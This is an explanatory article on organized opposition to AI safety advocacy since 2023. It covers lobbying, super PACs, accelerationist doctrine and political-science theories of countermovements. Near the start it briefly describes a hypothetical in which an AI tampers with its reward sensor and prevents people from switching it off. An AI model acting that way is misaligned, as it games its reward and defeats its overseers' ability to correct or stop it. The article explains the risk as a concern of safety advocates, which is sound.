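# Organized opposition to AI safety advocacy since 2023

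## The public turn of 2023 and the groups that opposed it

AI safety advocates try to get companies and governments to act against catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Since 2023 they have met organized opposition, mostly in the United States. Investors and some AI companies lobby against safety bills, political committees spend against candidates who support such bills, an online movement argues for building AI faster, and officials have withdrawn rules that the advocates had worked for. Most of this came after the advocates began to address the public, which many had long avoided, partly for fear of such a reaction.

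Advocates most fear losing control of an AI system more capable than its makers. Developers train a system to score well on some measure, but it can score well without doing what they wanted. Holden Karnofsky gave a simple example in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), published by Coefficient Giving, a large funder of safety work then called the Open Philanthropy Project. A program that learns by maximizing a numerical reward might, once capable enough, tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, set the reward to its maximum, and then keep people from switching the program off. It could look safe in testing, because only a capable system with wide access to the real world could do this. Some advocates think such an event could end in human extinction. Advocates also worry about people using AI to cause mass harm, and about competition leaving companies little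 time for precautions.

### The quiet norms

Before 2023, many people worried about AI risk chose not to publicize their fears. They preferred research and private persuasion of experts to media work and public campaigns. Karnofsky, who was one of them, explained his reasons in a 2016 essay. He expected publicity to produce crude media stories, which would make premature regulation more likely, and he expected AI researchers who opposed such regulation to become hostile to any talk of risk. He thought regulation at that time would probably do harm because existing AI systems posed few risks. He believed the crude stories had already begun, but the hostility was still mostly a prediction. His team had asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers and held 25. It met fewer strong skeptics than it expected, though a few prominent people it suspected of skepticism declined to talk.

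There were other reasons to keep quiet. Miles Brundage's 2017 career guide, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, steered readers toward research because advocates had few good proposals to promote yet, though it allowed that advocacy might become critical later. Scott Alexander's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (2022) lists the harm that a climate-style campaign against AI companies would do. It would hurt the companies most capable of shame, then DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and hand the lead to less careful rivals or to China. It would endanger an alliance in which those companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the newest models. Ordinary AI researchers might come to see safety people as Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Alexander was willing, with open distaste, to accept rules that the big companies helped to draft. He called this "regulatory capture",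 which means the shaping of rules by the regulated industry, or by some firms in it, for their own benefit. Critics later used the same phrase as an accusation against safety advocates.

By the end of that year, the norms were loosening. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, described a "quasi-taboo" on the idea of slowing AI down and reviewed the reasons people gave for it. Some thought it was hopeless to try to convince AI professors, let alone humanity. Others found it unpleasant to obstruct somebody else's project, or pictured sabotage when they heard "slow down". Grace thought many of these reasons were at least somewhat wrong, and noticed that people tended to move toward her view when she argued with them.

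The norms of staying quiet were a tendency and never bound everyone, but their reach is hard to establish because the testimony comes from insiders describing their own circles. Grace claimed to offer only one person's view of a large community. In a 2023 thread on the forum LessWrong, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, one organizer recalled thinkers who had little faith in public discussion and sometimes discouraged others from broad outreach. But a commenter from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, replied that he had shifted much of his time from technical work to outreach in 2022. Another commenter pointed to a YouTube channel that had run since 2017 and a journalist who had written for Vox since 2018.

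### The public turn

The main events fall within about fifteen months:

- In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a conversational program that showed people outside the field how far AI had come.
- In March 2023 the signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.
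- On May 16, 2023 a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rules for AI, with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among the witnesses.
- On May 30, 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.
- In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that included transparency requirements for developers.
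- In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest AI models, with the Center for AI Safety's political arm as a sponsor.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest safety organizations, changed course in the same period after two decades spent mostly on theory. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) dated its new wave of outreach to an early 2023 article in TIME magazine by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher. In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, chief executive Malo Bourgon explained the change by saying that ChatGPT had widened the range of ideas that people, including policymakers, were willing to discuss. MIRI now wanted an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans, and expected to prioritize policy and communications over research.

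The release that gave safety advocates an audience also showed investors how much money AI might make, which makes it harder to tell from dates alone what caused the opposition.

The public appeals differed widely in what they asked for. The pause letter, which drew 31,810 signatures, called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, legal liability for harm, and a government moratorium if the laboratories would not stop quickly. The extinction statement proposed no policy. Its aim, according to a preamble partly reproduced in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), was to make the most severe risks easier to talk about. The absence of policy demands may explain why it attracted people whom a pause would have restricted. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Altman, Demis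 Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership. Later demands went further than the pause. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute began collecting signatures, eventually more than 134,000, for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Some activists protested in the streets, and a few went on hunger strike.

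### Who the opponents are

Among these groups, accelerationists and venture investors want the fewest restraints on AI. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022 and wants AI and other technology to develop as fast as possible. The best-known investors on this side are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of Andreessen Horowitz, which backs many technology startups. In *The AI factions* (2026), a guide to American AI politics, Kate Gage places the investors in the "Tech Right". According to Gage, they believe that AI will bring abundance, that regulation entrenches incumbent companies and helps China, and that a single federal law should override state laws. Investors have a financial stake that anonymous posters lack, so inferring one group's motives from the other's writings is risky.

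The large AI developers have a mixed record. At the May 2023 hearing, senators of both parties discussed a national AI regulator and Altman supported the idea, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary OpenAI Hearing* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that Altman and other technology leaders welcomed some forms of oversight but cautioned against others. This caution turned into opposition when legislators proposed specific bills such as SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed. Meta also had an interest in protecting its open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, because some safety proposals would have restricted them. By 2026, developers and their executives were funding both sides. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the same political network as Andreessen and Horowitz, while Anthropic funded a rival network that favors binding rules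 for the leading laboratories.

Many academic researchers and AI-ethics critics object to the extinction warnings because they regard the danger as speculative and the talk about it as a distraction from harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions and the exploitation of workers. The first entry in the pause letter's reference list is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Within days of the letter's release, the four replied that its signatories had focused on imaginary minds and neglected what companies were doing to people now. They asked for regulation that would force companies to be transparent. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also thought the fear of extinction far-fetched, but he concluded that governments should regulate uses of AI and leave research alone.

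Ethics critics and safety advocates disagree less than their quarrel suggests. The pause letter's signatories asked about propaganda and lost jobs in the same paragraph as loss of control, and the Center for AI Safety said it was crucial to address harms people already experience.

Another group is officials who put speed and competition with China first. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order in January 2025, and his administration called its AI plan of that July "Winning the Race". The shift extends beyond the United States. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a late 2025 article in Transformer, describes the European Union as set to weaken and delay its own AI Act. The argument about China predates these officials' actions, since Alexander had called China the biggest problem with slowing AI through regulation in 2022, when explaining why safety people held back.

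These people do not form a single camp. Investors object that safety rules favor incumbent companies, yet several of those incumbents fought SB 1047. Ethics critics tend to distrust the investors, the incumbents and the safety advocates, and some want stricter laws than many safety advocates do. Gage also identifies a faction of "AI Populists", supported by tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, who see the problem as control of AI rather than the technology itself. One tracker of campaign money nonetheless counts their committees as "pro-safety". A person's view of extinction risk is therefore a poor guide to their view of regulation. Gage's account dates from November 2026, just after an election, and the factions of 2023 were less settled.

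### Disagreement and counter-mobilization

Counter-mobilization is organized action, with money, groups or campaigns, that aims to defeat another movement's demands. Hostile criticism alone does not qualify. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was only expressing disagreement when he called warnings about existential risk "irresponsible", a remark that Alexander was already quoting in 2022. The same is true of Bender and Gebru, and Gage finds no political spending by the AI-ethics faction even now. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs funded by Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman, is a clear case of counter-mobilization. Super PACs are US political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections. Transformer reports that the network launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who share its "pro-AI agenda" and oppose those who do not.

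Some cases are hard to classify as counter-mobilization. A manifesto may recruit people without directing them to act on any bill. A company that lobbies against one bill is counter-mobilizing on that bill, even if it sincerely supports other rules. An official who rescinds an order is exercising public office, so only a campaign to bring about that decision would count as counter-mobilization.

The opposition is older than the public turn if every dismissive remark counts, but most of the organized campaigns began afterward. Accounts differ on what caused these campaigns. The provocation account is that opponents organized because safety advocates went public. The postponement account is that they would have organized anyway once binding rules or large profits were at stake, and that the quiet norms only delayed them. The proposal account is that they were reacting more to particular demands,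 such as limits on open-weight models, than to publicity.

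## Three accounts of why the opposition organized

### Testimony from safety advocates

Some safety advocates think their own side helped cause the opposition. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, made this case in July 2024 in a personal post, *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*. He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. Its members raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, recruit students, favor people who share their worries when giving out jobs and grants, and try to prevent the release of research and model weights. Every advocacy group does some of this, but Ngo thought safety advocates do more than most because they judge actions by their consequences, feel great urgency, and concentrate on elites.

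Ngo argued that because outsiders cannot see motives, they ask who would gain power if a proposal succeeded. He considered this a useful habit, since people often invent arguments to justify taking power, but it means a well-argued policy can still meet resistance. His examples of resistance included criticism of decisions to withhold models, attacks on billionaire philanthropy, journalism that treated AI safety as a conspiracy, and an accelerationist movement focused on open-weight models, which he called open source.

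Ngo's argument has little to do with publicity. Advocates were already raising money and seeking influence when the norm was to work quietly, and he recommended informing the public because it looks less like a bid for power. If he was right, some of the quiet work also provoked opposition.

In the comments under the post, one reader could see how a pursuit of power might cause the other kinds of backlash but not how it had produced e/acc. Ngo replied that e/acc had come together to defend open models, partly because safety advocates attacked them, and he called this a "massive own goal". Another commenter disagreed, writing that accelerationists value open models only as a means to faster progress. They already had a strong motive to fight regulation, the commenter argued, and were "extremely likely" to have fought it anyway.

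Ngo answered that motives are common but organized political forces are rare. Silicon Valley had quarreled with the Democrats for years before it organized against them, and he argued that its enthusiasm for innovation might have gone into another cause if safety advocates had not been such a convenient enemy. He thought safety advocates' hostility to open models was perhaps the biggest single reason that e/acc grew from "random twitter anons" into an organized force. He cited e/acc flags that dared opponents to "come and take" their computer chips, and said SB 1047 had pushed libertarians he knew toward the movement. When the commenter asked for more, Ngo wrote that "no legible evidence" came to mind. He was relying on his impressions as one of the few people with close social ties to both groups.

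Even his examples do not quite fit his claim, because neither is specifically about open-weight models. The slogan about chips was a response to proposals to control computing power, and libertarians had several reasons to dislike SB 1047. Both examples do suggest that concrete proposals recruited people to e/acc, which supports the proposal account.

The commenter also argued that if nobody had criticized open models or introduced SB 1047, somebody would sooner or later have proposed another rule that accelerationists could not accept, and they would have organized then. Ngo responded that advocates could reduce the resistance by writing proposals that leave perhaps 20 percent of the dangerous scenarios uncovered, because covering the rest creates disproportionate pushback. He added that those who mainly fear large laboratories should basically ignore open models. Another participant doubted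 that this would have changed much. Applying the postponement account to open models alone, the participant argued that anything short of a promise that they would be fine forever would have had about the same effect, perhaps a little later.

A later reviewer of Ngo's post accepted its facts but thought its advice nearly irrelevant. The reviewer argued that in the American electoral system, an issue becomes more polarized as the public pays more attention to it and gives it more weight when voting. Advocates need that attention and weight to pass laws, so they must accept some polarization. On this view, better manners would not have helped, though the reviewer offered no evidence about AI in particular.

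In 2023, before most of the opposition existed, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, feared that the spring's outreach had been "too successful too soon", though he did not call it a mistake. He thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away, so by 2028 the warnings might look silly and embarrass the politicians who had repeated them, just as the real danger approached. He also suspected that most AI researchers still did not share the concern, and that this could produce significant pushback. He advised advocates to admit uncertainty about dates, avoid triumphalism, and work with AI-ethics critics on shared aims such as outside evaluation, licensing and liability.

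The pushback came, but not in the way he described in most detail. Opponents organized within about two years, while AI was improving quickly, so they were not exploiting a failed prediction. Some readers had told him that AI would still be impressive enough in 2033 to keep the warnings from looking foolish, and he conceded this was a strong counterargument. Disagreement among researchers did give opponents respected researchers who agreed with them, but the money came from investors and companies with their own reasons.

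### The dispute over a popular movement

By 2025 advocates were also arguing about whether to build a mass movement. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued against it in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025). He argued that movements hold together around fixed demands and that supporters feel betrayed when those demands change, while useful AI policy has to change with the technology. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would by 2025 have been defending an unworkable demand. Road-safety campaigners can move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone can count road deaths, but AI safety campaigners have no comparable way to show that the risk of extinction has fallen.

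Leicht also expected other causes to capture the movement. Arguments about loss of control are complicated and have not caught on as a political platform, so organizers would have to recruit people through their worries about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. These worries are easier to turn into demands and could come to set the movement's direction.

His other objections are that organizing the public could weaken support advocates already have. When the Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to strip a ban on state AI laws from a larger bill, senators believed that the public anger behind the vote was genuine. If safety funders had spent the previous months organizing that anger, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as astroturfing, a paid campaign disguised as a grassroots one. Protesters' worst behavior would also damage the reputations of researchers and policy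 groups, especially those with the same donors. Leicht preferred narrow organizations with a constituency of their own, such as Encode, a youth group that had made progress by working on laws against child sexual abuse material.

Two episodes give some support to the worry about guilt by association. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), the Center for AI Safety parted ways with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, just over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories, language he later said he regretted. In April 2026 somebody threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of the activist group PauseAI, which condemned the attack. It is unclear how much influence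 moderate groups lost because of either episode.

Radical protest can also help moderates. Leicht accepted research that found this but thought it applied only where the public could tell radicals from moderates. Transformer gives the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand home insulation. The public disliked the tactic, and the group said it had not achieved its goals. But Social Change Lab, which studies protest, credits the group with making insulation a prominent issue, after which more moderate campaigners won policy changes.

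People who want a broader movement reply that quiet methods have already failed. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will act on AI one way or another and that the constituencies that show up will shape the law. The Transformer article argues that safety advocates left a gap by working behind the scenes, and that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and a few violent individuals filled it. This nearly reverses the provocation account, though it is unclear why louder advocates would have kept the lobbyists away. Another advocate of mass organizing argues that moderation does little to prevent industry opposition, because the leading companies fought SB 1047 even though it was designed to be moderate.

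Leicht cited the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union as an example of a movement tied to a fixed demand. One reader objected that much the same coalition had since reassembled under the same leader with new demands, and that populist movements often thrive by enlarging their goals. But the reader added that this rarely produces good policy, which was Leicht's main concern. Sherman objected on moral grounds, telling Leicht that a small group in San Francisco has no right to decide who learns about the greatest danger to their families. Leicht answered that he welcomed public engagement and opposed only strategic efforts to incubate it. He added that nobody needs to build a movement if the public already cares as much as Sherman believes.

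Leicht and his critics agree that public anger can defeat the industry, as it did in the Senate, but they disagree about whether it remains effective once funded groups organize it. Neither side suggests that silence could have prevented the opposition. Leicht wrote that opponents would inevitably attack AI safety again, and argued that a movement would give them material to use. Publicity could therefore make opponents more effective even if it didn't create them, and this effect would not be visible from dates alone.

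### How threatened groups organize

Political scientists have studied similar problems for decades. David Truman's theory of 1951, which scholars call disturbance theory, gives the provocation account a simple mechanism. Walker (1983) summarized it in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*:

1. An economic or political change disturbs the lives of people who have an interest in common.
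2. They deal with each other more and become aware of that interest.
3. If their concern grows intense enough, they form an association.
4. The new association disturbs other people, who organize in turn.
5. Waves of organizing follow until the system settles, and then another disturbance starts the process again.

In Truman's scheme, ChatGPT would be the original disturbance, and the advocates' campaign would be a second one that prompted investors and developers to organize. But the scheme does not identify what disturbed them. It could have been an open letter, a bill, or the sudden growth of a market worth defending, so supporters of any of the three accounts can appeal to the scheme.

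Mancur Olson objected in 1965 that a shared threat is not enough to make people organize. If a lobby defeats a bill, the benefit goes to everyone the bill would have hurt, including those who contributed nothing, so each of them is tempted to leave the work to others. Taking part is also much harder for some groups than for others. By this reasoning, a few investors with fortunes at stake should organize much more readily than thousands of anonymous posters, none of whom would gain much from a victory.

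Walker's survey, which drew usable replies from 564 national associations in 1980 and 1981, found that groups got around Olson's problem by relying even more on money from outside their membership than on attracting and keeping members. If this holds for AI, resentment of safety proposals could circulate online for years and become a political force only when somebody funded it. Patrons would then be part of the answer to Ngo's question about what changed e/acc. The finding also makes Leicht's distinction between organic and incubated support less clear, because outside money sustains many groups that nobody calls fake. Walker left corporations out of the survey, so it offers little evidence about lobbying by companies such as Meta.

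Patrons also affect how long a fight lasts. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, a study of 26 gun control groups and 29 gun rights groups in the United States, found that both sides grew during policy fights and after events that drew attention to guns. Gun rights groups, which had more stable revenue, sustained their growth longer and depended far less on moments of public attention. Opponents of AI safety rules who have rich backers could likewise carry on long after the publicity that first prompted them to organize, so their persistence is not evidence against the provocation account.

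David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg proposed the most specific theory of countermovements in 1996. Simin Fadaee describes it in a chapter of Derichs and Fennert's *Women's Movements and Countermovements* (2014). A countermovement is likely to form if the original movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten some group's interests, and political allies are available to help the opponents organize. It is more likely to last if opponents can present the dispute as part of a larger conflict of values. Accelerationists do this when they describe a dispute about safety testing as a choice between progress and stagnation.

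Safety advocates had met the first two conditions by early 2024. They had won an executive order and a sponsor for SB 1047, and some of their demands threatened investors and developers of open-weight models. The 2024 election then gave opponents allies in the White House. Fadaee notes that a movement that looks unlikely to win rarely provokes an organized response, because it threatens nobody. That suggests opponents didn't organize earlier because advocates had asked legislators for little that anyone needed to stop.

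Scholars do not always separate a movement's success from its visibility. Mayer Zald and Bert Useem wrote in 1987 that movements of "any visibility and impact" create the conditions for a countermovement. A one-sentence statement about extinction is highly visible but costs nobody any money, while a bill that is about to pass may be very expensive for a company and nearly unknown to the public. The provocation account holds only if visibility is enough by itself to produce opposition, while the other accounts require something closer to a threat of binding rules.

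The American abortion conflict, from which much of this theory comes, fits the second pattern better. Staggenborg writes in *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* (2024) that opponents of abortion were organizing before *Roe v. Wade*, in response to state reforms and the opening of New York's first freestanding clinic in 1970, and that the Supreme Court's 1973 decision then energized them. These legal and practical gains drew opponents in, although supporters of abortion rights had also been demonstrating openly. Staggenborg adds that after a mixed ruling in 1992, both sides were eager to say they had lost, presumably because threats bring in supporters. Organizers on either side of the AI dispute have the same incentive, so they may overstate how threatened they feel.

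Opponents may have had no need to organize before 2023. *Advocacy Behavior and Conflict Expansion in Policy Debates* (Hojnacki, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2008) drew on more than 300 interviews with people in Washington who had worked on 98 randomly chosen issues between 1999 and 2002. Those who wanted to change a policy were generally more active than those who wanted to keep it. For example, 48.4 percent of the sides seeking change had drafted legislative language, compared with 23.3 percent of those defending existing policy. Defenders could watch and save their resources until a proposal gained momentum. The real gap was probably larger, because the researchers could not count defenders who felt so safe that they never mobilized.

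AI companies and their investors were in that position when the United States had almost no law aimed at advanced AI. Their silence is not evidence that they would have accepted rules from politer advocates. Hojnacki and colleagues' results favor the postponement and proposal accounts, since defenders act when a proposal has a chance of passing. The results still leave publicity an indirect role, because an open letter can help a proposal gain momentum.

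### Who benefits from quiet

The advocates who kept quiet hoped to avoid a fight. Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, gives a reason to think that keeping quiet suits whichever side is already winning. He argued that the outcome of a conflict depends on who takes part, and that every new participant changes the balance. If a dispute stays narrow enough, people can know the result in advance. The stronger side therefore tries to keep it private, often by attacking the government's capacity to intervene, while the losers appeal to public authority for help. He presented this as a way of looking at politics and did not claim to have proved it.

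In these terms, advocates turned to the public because they were losing in private. They had friends inside the laboratories, but the laboratories kept building more powerful systems. When advocates appealed to voters and legislators, they drew in possible allies, but also people who had not previously cared about AI safety, some of whom joined the other side. Schattschneider thought that no conflict could develop without a great consolidation of forces on both sides. An advocate could accept that the public turn provoked opposition and still think it right if the alternative was a quiet defeat. Schattschneider also warned that the greatest hazard to a cause is a bigger conflict that takes over the public's attention, a concern similar to Leicht's fear of capture.

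Pepper Culpepper reached a related conclusion in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of the rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan. His main finding, stated in the concluding chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." Voters can attend to only a few issues. On the others, politicians gain little by resisting business, and they defer to managers' expertise. They often hand decisions to committees of experts whom companies supply or help to choose. Managers get most of their influence from this deference and from superior lobbying, rather than from campaign donations. Once media coverage convinces politicians that voters are watching, deference becomes risky, and a side with less money can win.

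If Culpepper's finding applies to AI, low public attention helps the industry more than it helps safety advocates, at least once advocates want rules that cost companies money. That would weaken the case for regretting the public turn. Quiet lobbying also leaves little trace because it needs no manifesto or super PAC, so an observer could mistake years of successful private influence for years without opposition. The public turn may then have changed the form of the opposition more than its strength, by forcing companies and investors to fight in public for what they would otherwise have obtained in private. In this version of the postponement account, some of the opposition existed all along.

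Groups other than business can also use quiet methods. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper discusses research on Danish unions, which also benefit from private deals because they are strong and well connected. Safety advocates had a little of that standing. Transformer credits insiders with testing and transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act and with the British institute that evaluates new models. But expert standing protects a group only while officials respect experts, and such gains can easily be lost, as they were when the Trump administration reversed Biden's order.

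Salience does not guarantee that advocates win, either. Culpepper observed in 2021 that businesses had learned to fight high-profile political battles. Swiss companies lost popular votes on executive pay and immigration, but they defeated an inheritance tax by arguing that it would destroy small and medium-sized firms. Investors make a similar appeal when they describe AI rules as a burden on startups. However, Swiss business associations were united against the inheritance tax, while AI developers are divided.

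Delay may still have helped, because it gave advocates time to develop proposals. But Ngo expected that as AI became more important, struggles over it would attract more people who are extremely good at winning them. Opponents who organize late may therefore be richer and more skilled than those who organize early, in which case the delay made the fight harder.

### What each account predicts

All three accounts can be partly true, because different opponents may have reacted to different things. An anonymous accelerationist may have reacted to an article in TIME, Meta to a clause about open-weight models, and an investor to the first bill that might reduce their returns.

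Timing alone does little to distinguish the three accounts, and neither does money from investors, which all three would lead us to expect. Money from people with little at stake would be more informative, and would support the provocation account. Costly AI laws that nobody justified by the risk of extinction are a better test. If companies fought those laws just as hard, warnings about extinction were not necessary to provoke them. Amendments help distinguish the proposal account from the postponement account, because opponents of a particular clause should soften their opposition when legislators remove it, while opponents of any binding rule should find a new objection.

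| | Provocation account | Postponement account | Proposal account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Opponents organize soon after the letters and articles of 2023, even where no bill is pending | Opponents organize when binding rules look likely or profits grow large, whether or not advocates campaign | Opponents organize after a specific demand appears and relax if its sponsors drop it |
| Trigger | Publicity about extinction, calls for a pause, protests | Any rule with a serious cost, or a market worth defending | Particular terms, such as limits on open-weight models or liability for developers |
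| Who pays | People whom the campaign angered, including some with little money at stake | Companies and investors, roughly in proportion to what they could lose | Those whom the disputed terms would hurt, while other companies stay out or support the bill |
| Similar laws without extinction warnings | Little organized opposition | Opposition of similar strength where the cost is similar | Opposition varies with the terms, whatever the reason given for the law |
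| Public opinion | Warnings reduce support for safety rules or divide it by party | Opponents organize even where the public favors regulation and warnings do not reduce support | Support varies with the proposal more than with exposure to warnings |

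## What the accelerationists wrote

Effective accelerationism began before safety advocates went public. In May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT, four pseudonymous Twitter users introduced the idea in a newsletter. According to *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic history by Nadia Asparouhova in The New Atlantis, one of the four, "Beff Jezos", also announced it on Twitter and later admitted that the announcement was partly a joke. In December 2023, Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

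The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry about AI. Asparouhova lists effective altruism and AI safety as e/acc's chief adversaries, and the founders had opposed both from early on. Jezos recalls in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023) that the founders began "ripping on EAs and AI safety" and bonded over it. That source is a transcript of a live discussion on March 3, 2023, about three weeks before the pause letter came out. Marc Andreessen had apparently encountered the movement by then too, since the transcript's title pairs his Twitter handle with the name of another founder, Bayeslord. The public turn therefore cannot be the reason e/acc began, though it may have helped the movement grow.

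The founders did not reject all safety work. Asparouhova quotes Bayeslord calling "reliability engineering" valuable and complaining about people who said e/acc opposed research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). But he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". Some sympathizers worried that this kind of talk would backfire. In March 2023 the musician Grimes told the founders that they were frightening people at nonprofits into agitating for regulation. This reverses the provocation account, in which safety advocates provoked their opponents.

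### The argument from physics

The movement's doctrine dates from July 2022, when Jezos and Bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, tried to derive it from thermodynamics. They wrote it quickly, as a list of points, and the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Matter rearranges itself so as to draw energy from its surroundings, which helps it preserve and copy its own structure. The authors call this dissipative adaptation and credit the physicist Jeremy England.
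2. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and converts it to entropy (roughly, disorder).
3. Life copies itself because more copies use up free energy faster. Evolution is a special case of the same tendency.
4. Intelligence is a faster form of this adaptation, since it lets living things spot patterns that lead to resources. Consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold.
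5. Companies and states are larger organisms made of many agents. Capitalism moves resources to the useful ones, so it is a form of intelligence too.
6. People should help this process accelerate. In doing so they follow the "will of the universe" toward larger and smarter civilizations, which need not be biological.

The second step is weaker than it looks. Jezos and Bayeslord base it on a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that conflates three separate results in physics. The closest of them, Crooks's fluctuation theorem, compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backward. The ratio grows exponentially with the energy the process dissipates, which is why nobody sees a burnt log reassemble itself. But the theorem does not rank all possible futures by how much energy they use, or predict what corporations will do.

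Even if the physics were right, the argument's last step would need another premise, that whatever the universe tends toward is good, and *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* contains no argument for it. One reader replied under the post with a story about a doctor whose biology is fine but whose advice nobody would accept. The doctor declines to treat a woman's cancer because her death is the "will of the universe" and her body's nutrients will feed younger organisms.

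Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shares much of the accelerationists' forecast. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he predicts that if there is any competition in the universe, civilizations where humans play a secondary role will outperform those where humans insist on control. He thinks humans could end up as pets of their machines, and he sees this as a reason to change course.

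The doctrine also has internal problems. If physics guarantees the outcome, nobody needs to help, but if people can prevent it, physics does not settle what they should do. Jezos and Bayeslord also count states among their larger organisms, so by their account a legislature that responds to a new technology is adapting just as a company is. They could answer that regulation is usually a bad adaptation, but they would need a reason that does not come from thermodynamics.

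A more defensible version of the argument is prudential. Civilizations that stop adapting tend to lose to rivals or to the next disaster, so anyone who wants intelligent life to last should want it to keep growing and changing. This argument starts from a goal many people hold and doesn't rely on a theorem about entropy, but it leaves open whose intelligence lasts. Jezos and Bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance" to biological life, and they dismiss the worry that our successors might be unconscious by asserting that unconscious minds would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. They offer no evidence for this, although on their own view a great deal depends on it.

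Taken seriously, the doctrine has odd consequences, such as Jezos calling charity "a waste" in a Mother Jones article because, unlike a corporation, it does not sustain itself and grow. It is unclear how many supporters took it that seriously. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the technology critic Molly White describes both effective altruism and e/acc as a thin philosophical veneer over the industry's old impulses. Asparouhova is much friendlier but also doubts that the AI debate explains e/acc's popularity, because many of the technologists who liked it do not work on AI. She thinks they were tired of a decade of public anger at their industry. If she is right, few supporters would leave the movement if its physics were refuted.

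### Markets and planners

The same notes contain a much better argument, against central control. A regulator sees only part of what is happening, and information degrades as it travels up a hierarchy. Officials then have to act on models simple enough for people to understand, while what they are trying to steer is chaotic. If somebody corrupt reaches the top, the whole system goes wrong. Markets try many approaches at once, so one bad guess does less damage.

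Jezos and Bayeslord cite Fisher's theorem from evolutionary biology, which says that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness, to argue that rules making everyone do the same thing would slow adaptation. The analogy is loose, because fitness in biology means reproductive success, and a product can spread quickly while harming the people around its buyers.

Many e/acc supporters apply this to AI directly, arguing that a world of competing AI systems with different owners is safer than one in which a single government or company controls the only powerful system. Their fear of concentrated power is reasonable, and Buterin shares it. He complains of "far too many plans to save the world" that give a small group extreme and opaque power, and cites the OpenAI board's failed attempt to fire Sam Altman in November 2023 as a warning. But that fear is not always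 a reason to go faster. When Buterin polled people online on whether a technology too dangerous to set free should be given to a monopolist or delayed by ten years, they overwhelmingly chose delay.

Competition also corrects mistakes only if people survive them and somebody has a reason to fix them. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar power became cheap after worry about climate change had drawn in engineers and public money for decades. Buterin credits both to deliberate effort rather than to an "inexorable 'techno-capital machine'". AI developers in a race may each cut back on testing because the others do, even if all of them would prefer to be careful. And just as a balance of power among empires does not necessarily protect the people living between them, rival AI systems that keep each other in check do not necessarily protect humans.

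The argument for many competing experiments is strong if the first serious failure would be small and local, but a global and permanent failure might leave no chance for a second experiment.

### "Why AI Will Save the World"

In 2023, e/acc gained a rich and well-connected ally in Marc Andreessen. On June 6, a week after the extinction statement, Andreessen (2023) argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* that AI would improve nearly everything people care about and that public fear of it was a moral panic. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, reports that Andreessen told an interviewer he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels, and demands for regulation had got to the point where he "couldn't just let that continue".

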